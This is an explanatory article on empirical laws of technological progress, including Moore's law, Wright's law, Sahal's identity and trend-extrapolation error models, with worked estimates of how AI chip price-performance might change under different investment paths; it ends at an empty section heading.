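# Empirical laws of technological progress other than Moore's law, and what they say about AI

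## What is an empirical law of technological progress?

An empirical law of technological progress is a regularity in past data on how some measure of a technology improves, such as the cost of a solar panel or the number of bits on a square inch of disk. People fit a curve to the data, name it and use it to forecast. The most famous is Moore's law, about the number of components on a computer chip. It held for long enough that engineers, economists and AI forecasters looked for others. Some of the laws they found relate cost to the amount produced. Others describe trends in energy use, storage, or the computing used to train AI models, and a few describe how much research each new gain takes.

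### What Moore wrote

In 1965 Gordon Moore ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Moore explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that adding components to a simple chip makes each one cheaper, because a nearly fixed cost is spread over more of them. But each addition also raises the chance that a defect ruins the whole chip, so past some point the cost per component rises again. In any given year, then, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost per component. In 1965 it was about 50. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year and saw no reason for the pace to change for at least ten years. He therefore forecast 65,000 components per chip by 1975, which is ten doublings from 64. The forecast did not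 cover chip speed.

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) calculated how much each source of growth had contributed to the trend. Since 1959, the largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had fitted about 32 times as many components into a given area. Together these account for a 640-fold increase, but annual doubling required about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant that designers had stopped wasting space between components. Little waste remained, so he expected cleverness to contribute only one more factor of four. He therefore predicted that growth would slow, perhaps to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. The 640-fold growth from larger chips and finer lines over 16 years is a doubling every 1.7 years, which roughly supports his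 prediction.

Moore's two statements differ in pace, and they also count components on different chips. Tuomi (2002), in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, points out that Moore used the cheapest chip in 1965 and the most complex chip in 1975. By Tuomi's account, other people then stretched the law to mean a doubling of transistors every 18 months in the 1980s, and a doubling of computing power at fixed cost in the 1990s. Moore said in a *Scientific American* interview, *Gordon E. Moore* (Gibbs, 1997), that he "never said 18 months".

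Moore did not call his forecast a law. The Caltech engineer Carver Mead coined the phrase "Moore's law" in the 1970s, and *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) credits two 1977 magazine articles by Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, with making it popular. *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (Chris Mack, IEEE Spectrum, 2015) reports that Intel was preparing memory chips with about 32,000 components in 1975. That was within a factor of two of Moore's ten-year forecast, a thousandfold extrapolation from five data points. "Law" here means a curve that has fitted the data so far.

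### Four shapes of curve

People who argue about these laws mostly disagree about which curve the data follow. They usually plot the data on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor.

An **exponential** grows by a constant percentage in each period:

y = y₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here y₀ is the starting value, t is time and T is the doubling time. An exponential is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis and a linear time axis. Both of Moore's forecasts are exponential.

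A **power law** relates the quantity to some other variable x:

y = a × x^b

In a power law, y = ax^b, every doubling of x multiplies y by 2^b. Its graph is a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic. Wright's law, the main alternative to Moore's law as a general account of falling costs, has this form, with y as unit cost and x as the number of units ever made. If b is −0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts unit cost by about 20%.

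A **logistic**, or S-curve, begins as an exponential and levels off at a ceiling K:

y = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − m)))

The constant g is the early growth rate, and m is the date at which y reaches half the ceiling. On a logarithmic chart, the curve starts straight and bends until it is flat, but the bend shows up late. When a logistic has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early course is only 11% too high, a gap that ordinary scatter in the data would hide. About three doubling times later, the exponential is too high by a factor of two, and three doubling times after that, by a factor of nine.

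**Hyperbolic** growth has a percentage rate that itself rises as the quantity grows. The simplest case is

y = C / (D − t)

where C is a constant and D is a date at which the formula gives infinity. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If D is 16 years away, the next doubling takes eight years, then four, then two. On a logarithmic chart the line curves upward and becomes vertical at D. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a good hyperbolic fit tells a forecaster that growth has been accelerating and that something must break the pattern before D.

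### Converting growth rates

Sources quote the same pace as a yearly percentage, a yearly multiple, a doubling time or a number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If a quantity grows by a fraction r each year, then

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

At 49% growth a year, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.399, or 1.7 years. At fivefold growth a year (r = 4), it is 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

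| Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 2 years | 6.6 years | 32-fold |
| 49% | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | 54-fold |
| 59% | 18 months | 5 years | 100-fold |
| 100% | 12 months | 3.3 years | about 1,000-fold |
| 400% (fivefold) | 5.2 months | 1.4 years | about 10 million-fold |

The last column shows why it matters whether Moore's law means a doubling time of 12, 18 or 24 months. A cost that falls by a fraction d each year halves in ln 2 / −ln(1 − d) years, so a cost that drops 30% a year halves in a little under two years.

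A percentage growth rate can be either year-over-year or continuous, and the two give different doubling times. Mollick fitted a curve to 43 DRAM chips, the standard type of memory chip, and gave their improvement as 31% a year, or a doubling about every 26 months. The formula above, which uses a year-over-year rate, gives 31 months. His figures agree, to within a month, only if 31% is a continuous rate, the g in e^(gt), for which the doubling time is 0.693 / g. A 26-month doubling time is equivalent to year-over-year growth of 38%.

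### Sorting the laws

The most useful question about any of these laws is which variable it plots progress against. If progress depends only on time, it continues at the same pace regardless of spending. If it depends on cumulative production, it stalls when production stops. If it depends on research effort, freezing the research budget slows it, and the same budget may produce less progress each year. All three kinds of law can fit past data equally well, because time, production and research have mostly risen together, but their predictions differ widely if investment in AI surges or collapses.

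The laws also describe different parts of AI progress. Some describe how much computation chips provide per dollar or per unit of energy. Total training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, depends on the chips and on how much developers spend on them. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Measured capability depends on chips, spending and algorithms, so a trend in capability already includes their effects. A forecaster who adds chip progress to a capability trend counts the same gains twice.

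| Law or trend | What it tracks | Measured against | Where it acts on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | Components per chip | Time | Chips |
| Wright's law | Cost per unit | Cumulative production | Chips |
| Dennard scaling | Power use per unit of chip area | Transistor size | Chips |
| Koomey's law | Computations per unit of energy | Time | Chips |
| Huang's law | Speed of Nvidia's processors on AI calculations | Time | Chips |
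| Rock's law | Cost of a chip factory | Time | Chips |
| Kryder's law | Bits per unit area of magnetic disk | Time | Data storage |
| Nielsen's law | Connection speed of a high-end home internet user | Time | Data transfer |
| AI scaling laws | A model's prediction error | Model size, data and training compute | Total compute |
| Algorithmic efficiency trend | Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Time | Algorithms |
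| METR's time-horizon trend | Length of task an AI completes | Time | Measured capability |
| Falling research productivity | Proportional improvement per unit of research | Research effort | Chips and algorithms |

Metcalfe's law is not an empirical law of technological progress, though it often appears in lists of them. It holds that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of its users, because n users can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten users and 190 for twenty. The law relates value to size, not time, and describes no improvement in the technology, so a network that stopped gaining users in 1995 would still satisfy it. AI scaling laws also leave out time. They do describe how models improve with more compute and data, but using them to forecast progress requires a separate forecast of how fast compute and data will grow.

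### Targets and roadmaps

Nothing in physics makes chips improve on a timetable. Moore told Gibbs that his law had become "a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the effort. Mead gave Courtland much the same account in *Q&A*, an interview for the law's fiftieth anniversary, and stressed that engineers will not spend years on a problem unless they believe they can solve it. He had helped give them reason to believe this. Around 1970, he and his student Bruce Hoeneisen calculated that transistors could shrink to 150 nanometres, about a hundredth of the smallest size people had thought possible.

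Intel had a more particular reason to promote Moore's law. It relied on other firms for materials and manufacturing equipment, so it could keep pace with the law only if they did too. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) describes how Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law across the industry and established national and then international roadmaps. These roadmaps set the direction of innovation and used the forecast as a schedule for its pace.

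Firms that moved ahead of the schedule or fell behind it lost ground to competitors. Mollick's example is the 64-kilobit memory chip, which came to market around 1980. American manufacturers tried to get ahead on the next generation by building new techniques into this one, and ran into delays. Japanese firms upgraded their existing designs, reached the market almost two years earlier and took control of it. Mollick argues that before there were foreign rivals, the American delays would have delayed the whole generation and changed the shape of the curve.

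Tuomi rejects this whole story, arguing that Moore's law never drove the industry and never described it accurately. Part of his evidence is a chart that Moore published in 1979, on which most of Intel's recent chips fell between one and three orders of magnitude below the line. This counts against the claim that the law described chips in general. It counts less against the law as a claim about the most complex chip that manufacturers could build, since ordinary chips will always sit below that line. The evidence that the target set the pace is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Much of it is testimony from people who helped to set the target. Mollick found a steady pace in memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, which is what a roadmap would produce, but steady engineering might have produced it anyway.

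An industry can also keep meeting a target only while it can afford to. Moore told Gibbs in 1997 that Intel's research spending had risen from about $1.9 billion to $2.5 billion in a year, and that advances engineers once made "relatively casually" now took teams of PhDs. A straight line on a logarithmic chart doesn't show this rise in spending and effort. The industry's 2015 roadmap projected that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because making them smaller, though still physically possible, would no longer be economical, according to MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016).

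### Choosing what to count

The choice of metric can make a trend look more regular than it was. Moore's 1975 chart has no points for 1965 to 1968. He later explained that hardly any products of those years came close to the potential limit. Mollick judges that including those products would have made the line much less regular. When Noyce reprinted the chart in 1977, his label dropped the word "complex", so his readers mistook a selection of frontier chips for the history of all chips.

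Definitions that sound alike can also give different rates. Mack puts the doubling time for memory chips at about 18 months, while Mollick puts it at 26. Mack counts components per chip and Mollick counts transistors per square millimetre, so making a bigger chip at the same density raises Mack's count but not Mollick's.

A metric can also hide progress. Test scores that cannot exceed 100% must eventually level off, even if the AI systems taking the test keep improving, so an S-curve fitted to those scores reflects the test's ceiling. The length of task that an AI can complete has no such ceiling, which is one reason METR, a group that evaluates AI models, chose to measure it.

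## Do costs fall with time or with production?

In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of what an airplane cost against its place in the production sequence. Later airplanes cost less than earlier ones. According to Mishina (1999), in *Learning by New Experiences*, the graphs looked like straight lines once both axes were logarithmic, which makes the relation a power law:

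c = A × Z^(−b)

Here c is the cost of a unit, Z is the number of units made so far, A is the cost of the first unit and b is a constant called Wright's exponent. With b = 0.32, the second airplane costs 80% as much as the first, the fourth 64% and the eighth 51%. Each further 20% saving requires doubling the total number made, which takes one more airplane after the first but another thousand after the thousandth.

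Wright had data on few airplanes. Mishina reports that one of his sequences had fewer than 150 and another fewer than 40. Later writers also disagree about what he plotted. Mishina describes the cost of the Nth airplane, while *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* states Wright's hypothesis in terms of the average labor cost of all the airplanes built so far. The difference hardly matters for forecasting. If the average cost falls as N^−b, then after the first few airplanes the cost of the newest one is about 1 − b times the average, so it follows a power law with the same exponent.

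Wright left open whether factories were learning. Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve, though military buyers had been working with a similar idea for at least a decade. The causes Wright listed included more proficient workers, fewer disruptive changes, setup time spread over more units, and tooling that let less skilled people do the job. Mishina observes that Adam Smith gave almost the same reasons for the efficiency of a pin factory, and Smith tied them to the factory's daily output. A plant that builds 300 airplanes a month can afford better tooling than one that builds five, even if nobody there has learned anything.

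### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Other formulas use different variables. The generalised Moore's law uses only time. Goddard's law uses annual output, so cost rises again if output shrinks. The economist William Nordhaus combined time with cumulative production, and Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen combined annual output with cumulative production. In the table, t is time, q is annual output, and m and s are constants like b.

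| Law | What unit cost depends on | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | c = A × Z^(−b) |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | The same, with last year's Z |
| Generalised Moore | Time | c = A × e^(−mt) |
| Goddard | Annual production | c = A × q^(−s) |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | c = A × e^(−mt) × Z^(−b) |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | c = A × q^(−s) × Z^(−b) |

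Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested all six formulas on the inflation-adjusted unit costs of 62 technologies, ranging from transistors and solar power to beer. Each series covered between 10 and 39 years and had both cost and production figures for every year. They used hindcasting, which meant fitting each formula to the data up to a past date, forecasting the later costs and comparing those forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for every possible pair of forecast and target dates. They measured errors in logarithms, so that a forecast of double the true cost counted the same as a forecast of half. They pooled the errors in one statistical model that allowed some technologies to be harder to forecast than others.

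Wright's law gave the best forecasts, by a small margin. The generalised Moore's law did slightly worse at long range, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Goddard's law did significantly worse than the others at short range, which suggests that cumulative production holds some information that annual output lacks. But the gap was small, so economies of scale probably account for a good part of what looks like learning. Goddard's law makes a very different forecast only when annual output falls a lot, and the data hardly tested that case because such falls were rare.

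The combined formulas did badly. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's formula became less accurate in long-range forecasts, which Nagy and colleagues attribute to its extra constant, since an extra constant makes it easier to fit noise in past data. Nordhaus's formula fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and inconsistent that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

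Still, the choice of formula is not very important, because differences between technologies affected the errors about ten times as much as differences between the laws. Computing differed from other technologies only in how fast its costs fell. Beer also got cheaper roughly exponentially, by a few percent a year.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, also compared Wright's law with the generalised Moore's law, using data on 51 technologies. They fitted each law to only six years of data at a time, forecast up to 20 years ahead, and started every forecast from the latest actual cost. Wright's law again forecast slightly better. When one law's forecast was badly wrong, the other's was usually wrong by a similar amount in the same direction. Neither of these tests supports the finding of an earlier, smaller study by Alberth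 (2008) that Wright's law is vastly superior.

Even the slight lead overstates how well Wright's law forecasts costs, because Lafond and colleagues assumed that the forecaster already knows how much the industry will produce. A real forecaster has to guess future production, and any error in that guess carries over to the cost forecast. The sample is also favorable, since most of the series come from published studies of experience curves, and Lafond and colleagues kept only technologies that had improved significantly and whose production had grown. A forecaster therefore can't use these results to judge how likely a new technology is to get cheaper.

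### Sahal's identity

A law about time and a law about production forecast costs equally well because production itself tends to grow exponentially, as Devendra Sahal explained in 1979. Suppose cost falls at a continuous rate m and cumulative production grows at a continuous rate g.

c = c₀ × e^(−mt)

Z = Z₀ × e^(gt)

The second equation gives t = ln(Z/Z₀)/g. Putting that into the first gives

c = c₀ × (Z/Z₀)^(−m/g)

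This is Wright's law with exponent b = m/g. The consulting firm BCG had made the same point in words in 1968, telling businesses that if accumulated output grows by a steady percentage, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year.

If a technology's cost falls 10% a year while its cumulative production grows 40% a year, the continuous rates are m = −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and g = ln 1.4 = 0.336, so b = m/g = 0.31 and cost falls by about 20% per doubling. While cumulative production keeps growing at 40%, the two laws give identical forecasts. If that growth drops to 10% a year, the generalised Moore's law still gives a 10% annual fall in cost, but Wright's law gives a fall of about 3%, since 1.1^(−0.31) ≈ 0.97. After ten years at the slower growth rate, cost is down 65% under the first forecast and 26% under the second.

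A year after production growth slows, the two laws would still be hard to tell apart, because cumulative production reacts slowly. Suppose annual output has grown 40% a year for a long time and then starts growing at 10%. Cumulative production at that point is only 3.5 times the latest year's output, so it still rises 31% in the first year, and by Wright's law cost still falls 8%. The yearly fall in cost shrinks to about 4% by the tenth year, for a total fall of 43% over the ten years.

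Both hindcasting studies found that real technologies fit the identity quite closely. The table shows some of the estimates by Lafond and colleagues, converted to yearly percentages.

| Technology | Yearly change in cost | Yearly growth of cumulative production | m/g | Fitted exponent | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | −45% | 84% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 47% |
| Transistors | −39% | 79% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
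| Solar panels | −11% | 37% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Beer | −4% | 16% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 15% |
| Primary aluminum | −2% | 10% | 0.24 | 0.21 | 13% |
| Wind turbines | −4% | 43% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 5% |

Wind turbines fit worst, and their production growth was also by far the most erratic of the six. The last column offers little support for the common rule of thumb that costs fall 20% per doubling. Lafond and colleagues suspect that the rule came from a biased selection of early examples.

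Their data also include milk, for which they had a measure of performance instead of cost. Performance improved by about 2% a year while cumulative production grew by 0.7%, so the fitted exponent is 2.6, equivalent to an 83% fall in cost per doubling. At that rate, cumulative production takes a century to double. Dairy farming probably improved with time, and the volume of milk had little to do with it. A high learning rate can mean that production grew slowly while something else caused the progress.

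Uneven sales are only of limited help in telling the laws apart, because adding up past output smooths out the variation. For primary aluminum, the standard deviation of yearly growth was about 26 percentage points for output and about four for cumulative output.

This smoothness also explains what went wrong with Nordhaus's formula. If cumulative production grows steadily, his formula makes cost fall at the rate m + bg, and past data determine only that sum. In the example above, the sum is 0.105. It could come from m = 0 and b = 0.31, which attributes the whole decline to production, or from m = 0.105 and b = 0, which attributes it all to time. Even m = 0.21 and b = −0.31 fits, although it would mean that making more of the product raises its cost. Which pair the regression produces depends on random noise in the data, and the pairs give very different forecasts once production speeds up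 or slows down.

### Does production cause the fall?

Low prices also increase sales, so falling costs may cause production to grow, rather than the reverse. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain the problem with a simple model that Nordhaus devised. Suppose experience has no effect on cost. Cost falls 5% a year because of advances elsewhere, each 1% cut in price raises demand by 1%, and demand grows by a further 5% a year on its own. Production then grows about 10% a year while cost falls 5%. Fitting Wright's law to these numbers gives an exponent of 0.5, or a 29% fall in cost per doubling, even though production causes none of it. In this case, a government subsidy for production would not bring down the cost.

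To get around this, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied American military production in the Second World War, when buyers hardly cared about price. Defense spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces chose what to order based on events at the front. Production also shot up, leveled off and then fell, so it tracked time less closely than it does in peacetime. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labor hours per car kept falling, more or less in line with cumulative production, whereas Goddard's law predicts that they would rise as output dropped.

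The study used three sets of data and estimated the effect of experience alongside a time trend that was the same for every product.

| Data | Coverage | Fall per doubling, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours per unit | 152 monthly series, mostly for aircraft | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 523 military products, early and late in the war | 4% | 60% |
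| Contract prices | Seven procurement branches | 7% | 54% |

In the labor data, a regression on experience alone gives a fall of 20% per doubling, the same as Wright's figure. Adding a time trend and using month-to-month changes instead of levels reduces the fall to 14%. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that production experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

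"Roughly half" is about as precise as the evidence allows. The contract-price result is the weakest. When Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer gave each branch its own time trend, the effect of experience vanished, although the margin of error was wide enough to include their original estimate. They also had to estimate how much of each product the country had made before the war. Other plausible estimates mostly increase the share attributed to time rather than experience, but not beyond about 70%. The time trend also doesn't really explain why costs fell, because it combines every improvement that does not depend on a product's own output, such as ideas borrowed from other industries.

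Boeing's B-17 bomber is a harder case for Wright's law. Mishina found that the first five production airplanes delivered from the Seattle plant in September 1941 took 142,837 labor hours each. By August 1944 each airplane took 15,316 hours, and a simple fit gives a fall of 28% per doubling of cumulative production. Then Boeing cut B-17 output while it converted the plant to a newer bomber, and by December the hours per airplane had risen to 21,357. Cumulative production can only go up, so Wright's law alone cannot explain this increase. Mishina rejected cumulative production as the source of the savings. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer answer that his finding does not generalize to their much larger collection of products, and the Ford armored car is evidence against it.

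Costs can track cumulative production even if factory workers learn nothing from making the product. *What's Experience Got to Do With It?* (Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, 2000) studied 221 specialty chemicals made by one large American company, using its research records. The chemicals whose costs tracked cumulative output most closely were ones the company had deliberately worked on, mainly through research into the production process. Production experience had generally not prompted or guided that research. But chemicals with high past output also had high expected future output, and a cheaper process is worth more the more the company expects to use it. On this account, managers' expectations of demand drive the savings. A credible promise of future orders might then lower costs before the orders arrive, which neither Wright's law nor the generalised Moore's law predicts.

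Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite work by Funk and Magee showing that technologies can also improve a good deal before commercial production begins. Overall, the evidence favors a mixture of the two laws. Their weights vary from product to product, and nobody can estimate them well from a period of steady growth.

### Technologies that stopped getting cheaper

Costs sometimes stop falling while production continues. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) splits the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006 into fuel, plant construction, and operation and maintenance. Fuel cost per unit of electricity is the price of delivered coal divided by the coal's energy content and the plant's efficiency. The first plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. The average was above 30% by the 1960s and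 then stayed there, because the remaining ways to raise efficiency cost more than they saved. Construction cost per kilowatt of capacity fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then leveled off. Pollution controls account for at least part of the rise.

The price of coal fluctuated for more than a century without a trend. McNerney and colleagues argue that this is normal for a traded commodity, because a predictable fall in price would offer traders an easy profit. As the plants improved, coal became a larger part of the total cost, and its price set a floor that better engineering could not lower. A curve fitted to costs before 1970 would have predicted neither the floor nor the rise in construction costs.

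Nuclear power is the usual example of "negative learning", in which costs rise as experience accumulates. A National Academies account of expert talks on energy technology lists American and French reactors as cases, along with the Lockheed TriStar airliner. These examples count against the generalised Moore's law as much as against Wright's, because costs rose over time as well as with experience.

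### What the two laws imply for AI chips

Suppose, as a rough picture of recent years, that the computing power sold in AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, while price-performance, the computing power a dollar buys, grows 1.49-fold. If sales have grown at that pace for some time, cumulative production grows 2.5-fold a year too. Sahal's identity then gives

b = ln 1.49 / ln 2.5 = 0.44

and the price of computing power falls 26% with each doubling of cumulative production. That is close to the figure for solar panels and well below the one for transistors.

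The estimate is only an illustration, because it rests on about three years of data. Growth was steady over that period, so the data cannot separate the effect of production from the effect of time, and b is just a ratio of two growth rates, sensitive to both. The same price trend would imply a fall of 33% per doubling if sales had grown twofold a year, and 22% if they had grown threefold.

Prices also track costs poorly when profit margins change, as Lafond and colleagues warn about their own data. If a chipmaker's gross margin, the part of the price left after production costs, had gone from 60% to 75% over the three years, the price would have risen 1.6-fold relative to cost, and the true cost of computing power would have fallen by about 34% per doubling instead of 26%. If competition later pushed the margin back to 60%, the price would drop by more than a third without any technical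 progress.

It's also unclear which production to count. AI chips benefit from what manufacturers learn by making chips for phones and ordinary computers. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite a study by Irwin and Klenow, which found that experience spilled over strongly between memory-chip firms, even across national borders. If most of the relevant experience comes from outside AI, a drop in AI chip sales would slow the fall in costs less than the simple version of Wright's law implies.

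With those cautions, the table shows by what factor price-performance would improve over five years under each law if investment in AI speeds up, holds steady or slows. In the last column, half the current rate of progress is attributed to time and half to production, as the wartime results roughly suggest.

| Sales of AI computing power over the next five years | Generalised Moore's law | Wright's law | Half and half |
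|---|---|---|---|
| Grow fourfold a year | 7.3 | 19 | 12 |
| Keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Stay at today's level | 7.3 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Fall by 80% and stay there | 7.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Under Wright's law, progress would slow even if sales only stopped growing. Cumulative production would double twice in five years, after more than six doublings in the previous five. Annual improvement in price-performance would fall from 49% to 23% in the first year and 7% in the fifth.

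The mixed column may still overstate progress during a slump. The wartime factories mostly built fixed designs in large numbers, while AI chips improve largely through new designs, which companies pay for years in advance. If chip companies make research decisions as the chemical company did, they would cut research as soon as they expected lower sales. Some of the progress that now seems to come with time would then slow too.

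## How large are the errors when a trend is extrapolated?

The forecasts for AI chips above are single numbers, such as a 7.3-fold improvement over five years. A forecaster also needs to know how far off such a number is likely to be. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived the likely error from a simple model and tested the result on the costs of 53 technologies. Solar panels cost $0.82 a watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. Farmer and Lafond expected that to continue, but gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

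### A random walk with drift

The usual way to extrapolate a trend is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treat each year's deviation from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond treat deviations as permanent. In their model, the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels 10% more expensive this year, they stay 10% more expensive than they would have been, unless a later shock cancels the increase.

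To forecast the cost τ years ahead, start from the latest cost and extend the average change over the past m years. The estimated trend is

μ̂ = (y_t − y_(t−m)) / m

and the forecast is y_t + μ̂τ. The actual outcome is y_t + μτ plus τ new shocks, so

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (n_(t+1) + … + n_(t+τ))

The variances of independent shocks add up, so the future shocks contribute τK². The estimated trend is an average of m yearly changes, each with variance K², so its own variance is K²/m. Multiplying the trend by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the total is

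variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, so more past data doesn't reduce it. The τ²/m term comes from uncertainty about the trend, and it is the larger of the two when the forecast covers a longer period than the past data. The table applies the formula to a ten-year forecast. Its last column uses K = 0.15, the value for solar panels, and gives the factor by which the forecast would be off if the error were one standard deviation.

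| Yearly changes in the data (m) | Future shocks (τ) | Uncertain trend (τ²/m) | Standard deviation of error | Factor if K = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 33.3 | 6.6K | 2.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 5.5K | 2.3 |
| 15 | 10 | 6.7 | 4.1K | 1.8 |
| 33 | 10 | 3.0 | 3.6K | 1.7 |

Three years of data therefore give an error about 1.6 times as large as 15 years do, if the forecaster already knows K. A forecaster who must estimate K from the same few changes should use Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. A 95% range then extends 2.1 standard errors either way with 15 changes, but 4.3 with three. For the same estimated K, the range from three years of data is over three times as wide on a logarithmic scale as the range from 15 years.

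### How the formula did in tests

Farmer and Lafond ran hindcasts from every possible starting year, each time using only the previous five yearly changes. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

Farmer and Lafond explain the excess by autocorrelation, meaning that a good year tends to follow a good year. They replaced the independent shocks with

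n_t = v_t + θv_(t−1)

where the v's are independent and θ is the part of each shock that recurs a year later. Setting θ to 0.63 matched the errors well at almost every horizon. With that value, a chance 10% fall in cost brings a further fall of about 6% the next year. Shocks then build up instead of canceling, and a lucky streak in a short history looks like a fast trend. For a ten-year forecast, this raises the typical error by about a third with 15 years of data and by about a quarter with three.

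Farmer and Lafond chose the 0.63 to fit the errors, so it is partly a correction factor. Direct estimates from the individual technologies averaged only 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors at short horizons. The difference may reflect trends that change speed, which the model doesn't allow for.

Longer histories gave better forecasts, up to 16 years, the longest that Farmer and Lafond could test on a reasonable number of technologies. Discarding older data because recent progress looks faster therefore usually makes forecasts less accurate. Beyond about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. The test also somewhat favored trend extrapolation, because it left out technologies that a forecaster at the time could not have known to drop. Of the original 66, Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement over the full period,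 including nuclear power, whose cost had risen.

Lafond and colleagues showed that the error variance formula for trends over time also applies to forecasts from Wright's law if cumulative production grows at a constant rate.

### Series that are only a few years old

Many AI trends rest on a few years of data, so for any forecast longer than that, most of the error comes from the trend term. In the random-walk model, adding data points within the same period does not make the estimated trend more certain, because the estimate depends only on the first and last values. The trend is as uncertain with 50 AI models over three years as with four. More points do help if the scatter is mostly measurement error, which does not carry over from one AI model to the next.

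Fast trends also tend to be erratic. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly logarithmic rate of improvement. The price-performance of AI chips in the earlier example grew 1.49-fold a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.40, so K would be about 0.32. With three years of data and θ = 0.63, the one-standard-deviation range around the five-year forecast of 7.3-fold runs from 1.7-fold to 32-fold. That range includes all but one of the twelve figures in the earlier table, which compared three laws under four paths for AI investment. Transistors had a K of 0.24, lower than the general pattern predicts, and using that value narrows the range to between 2.5-fold and 22-fold.

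These figures are based on the volatility of unit costs in other industries. Training compute or test scores might be more or less volatile, and a few years of data are not enough to tell.

### Two solar forecasts against the outcome

In 2013 Nagy and colleagues used data from 1977 to 2009 to forecast that electricity from residential solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. The range showed the expected size of the error and was not a confidence interval, so an outcome outside it would not have been very surprising.

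This forecast should be compared with the cost of residential solar, not utility-scale solar (large ground-mounted plants), which is much cheaper. American utility-scale solar reached about 6 cents in 2017, three years ahead of a government target, but Enerdata's *The US DoE expands the SunShot program after having reached 2020 goal* put residential solar at about 16 cents at that time. *Documenting a Decade of Cost Declines for PV Systems* (2021), from NREL, the American government's renewable energy laboratory, reports that by early 2020 unsubsidized residential solar had come 93% of the way from its 2010 price to a target of 10 cents. The price of an installed system had fallen 64% since 2010. If the cost of the electricity fell by at least as much, the 93% figure implies that it was at least 11.5 cents. The central forecast was therefore too low by a factor of about two, and the outcome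 was near the top of the forecast range or just above it.

The likely reason is that panels are only part of the cost of a household system. Feldman, Ramasamy and colleagues (2021), in *U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System and Energy Storage Cost Benchmark*, found that panel prices had dropped 85% since 2010, but "soft" costs such as labor, permits, sales and overhead fell more slowly. Nagy and colleagues had assumed that industrial-scale solar power costs about two-thirds as much as residential, but by 2020 a large plant cost about $1 per watt to install and a household system $2.71. Applying their two-thirds ratio to the forecast gives 4 cents for large plants, with a range of 2 to 8. The actual cost was below 6 cents but still above the next target of 3, so the adjusted forecast did well.

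Farmer and Lafond's forecast for the panels alone was even more accurate. A fall of 10% a year from $0.82 gives about $0.41 per watt in 2020, and their formula gives a one-standard-deviation range of $0.23 to $0.73. Feldman and colleagues used an American price of $0.41 for early 2020. But the two prices are in dollars from six years apart, and American buyers paid more than the world average. Correcting for both differences would put the actual price somewhat below the central forecast.

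### Experts against trend models

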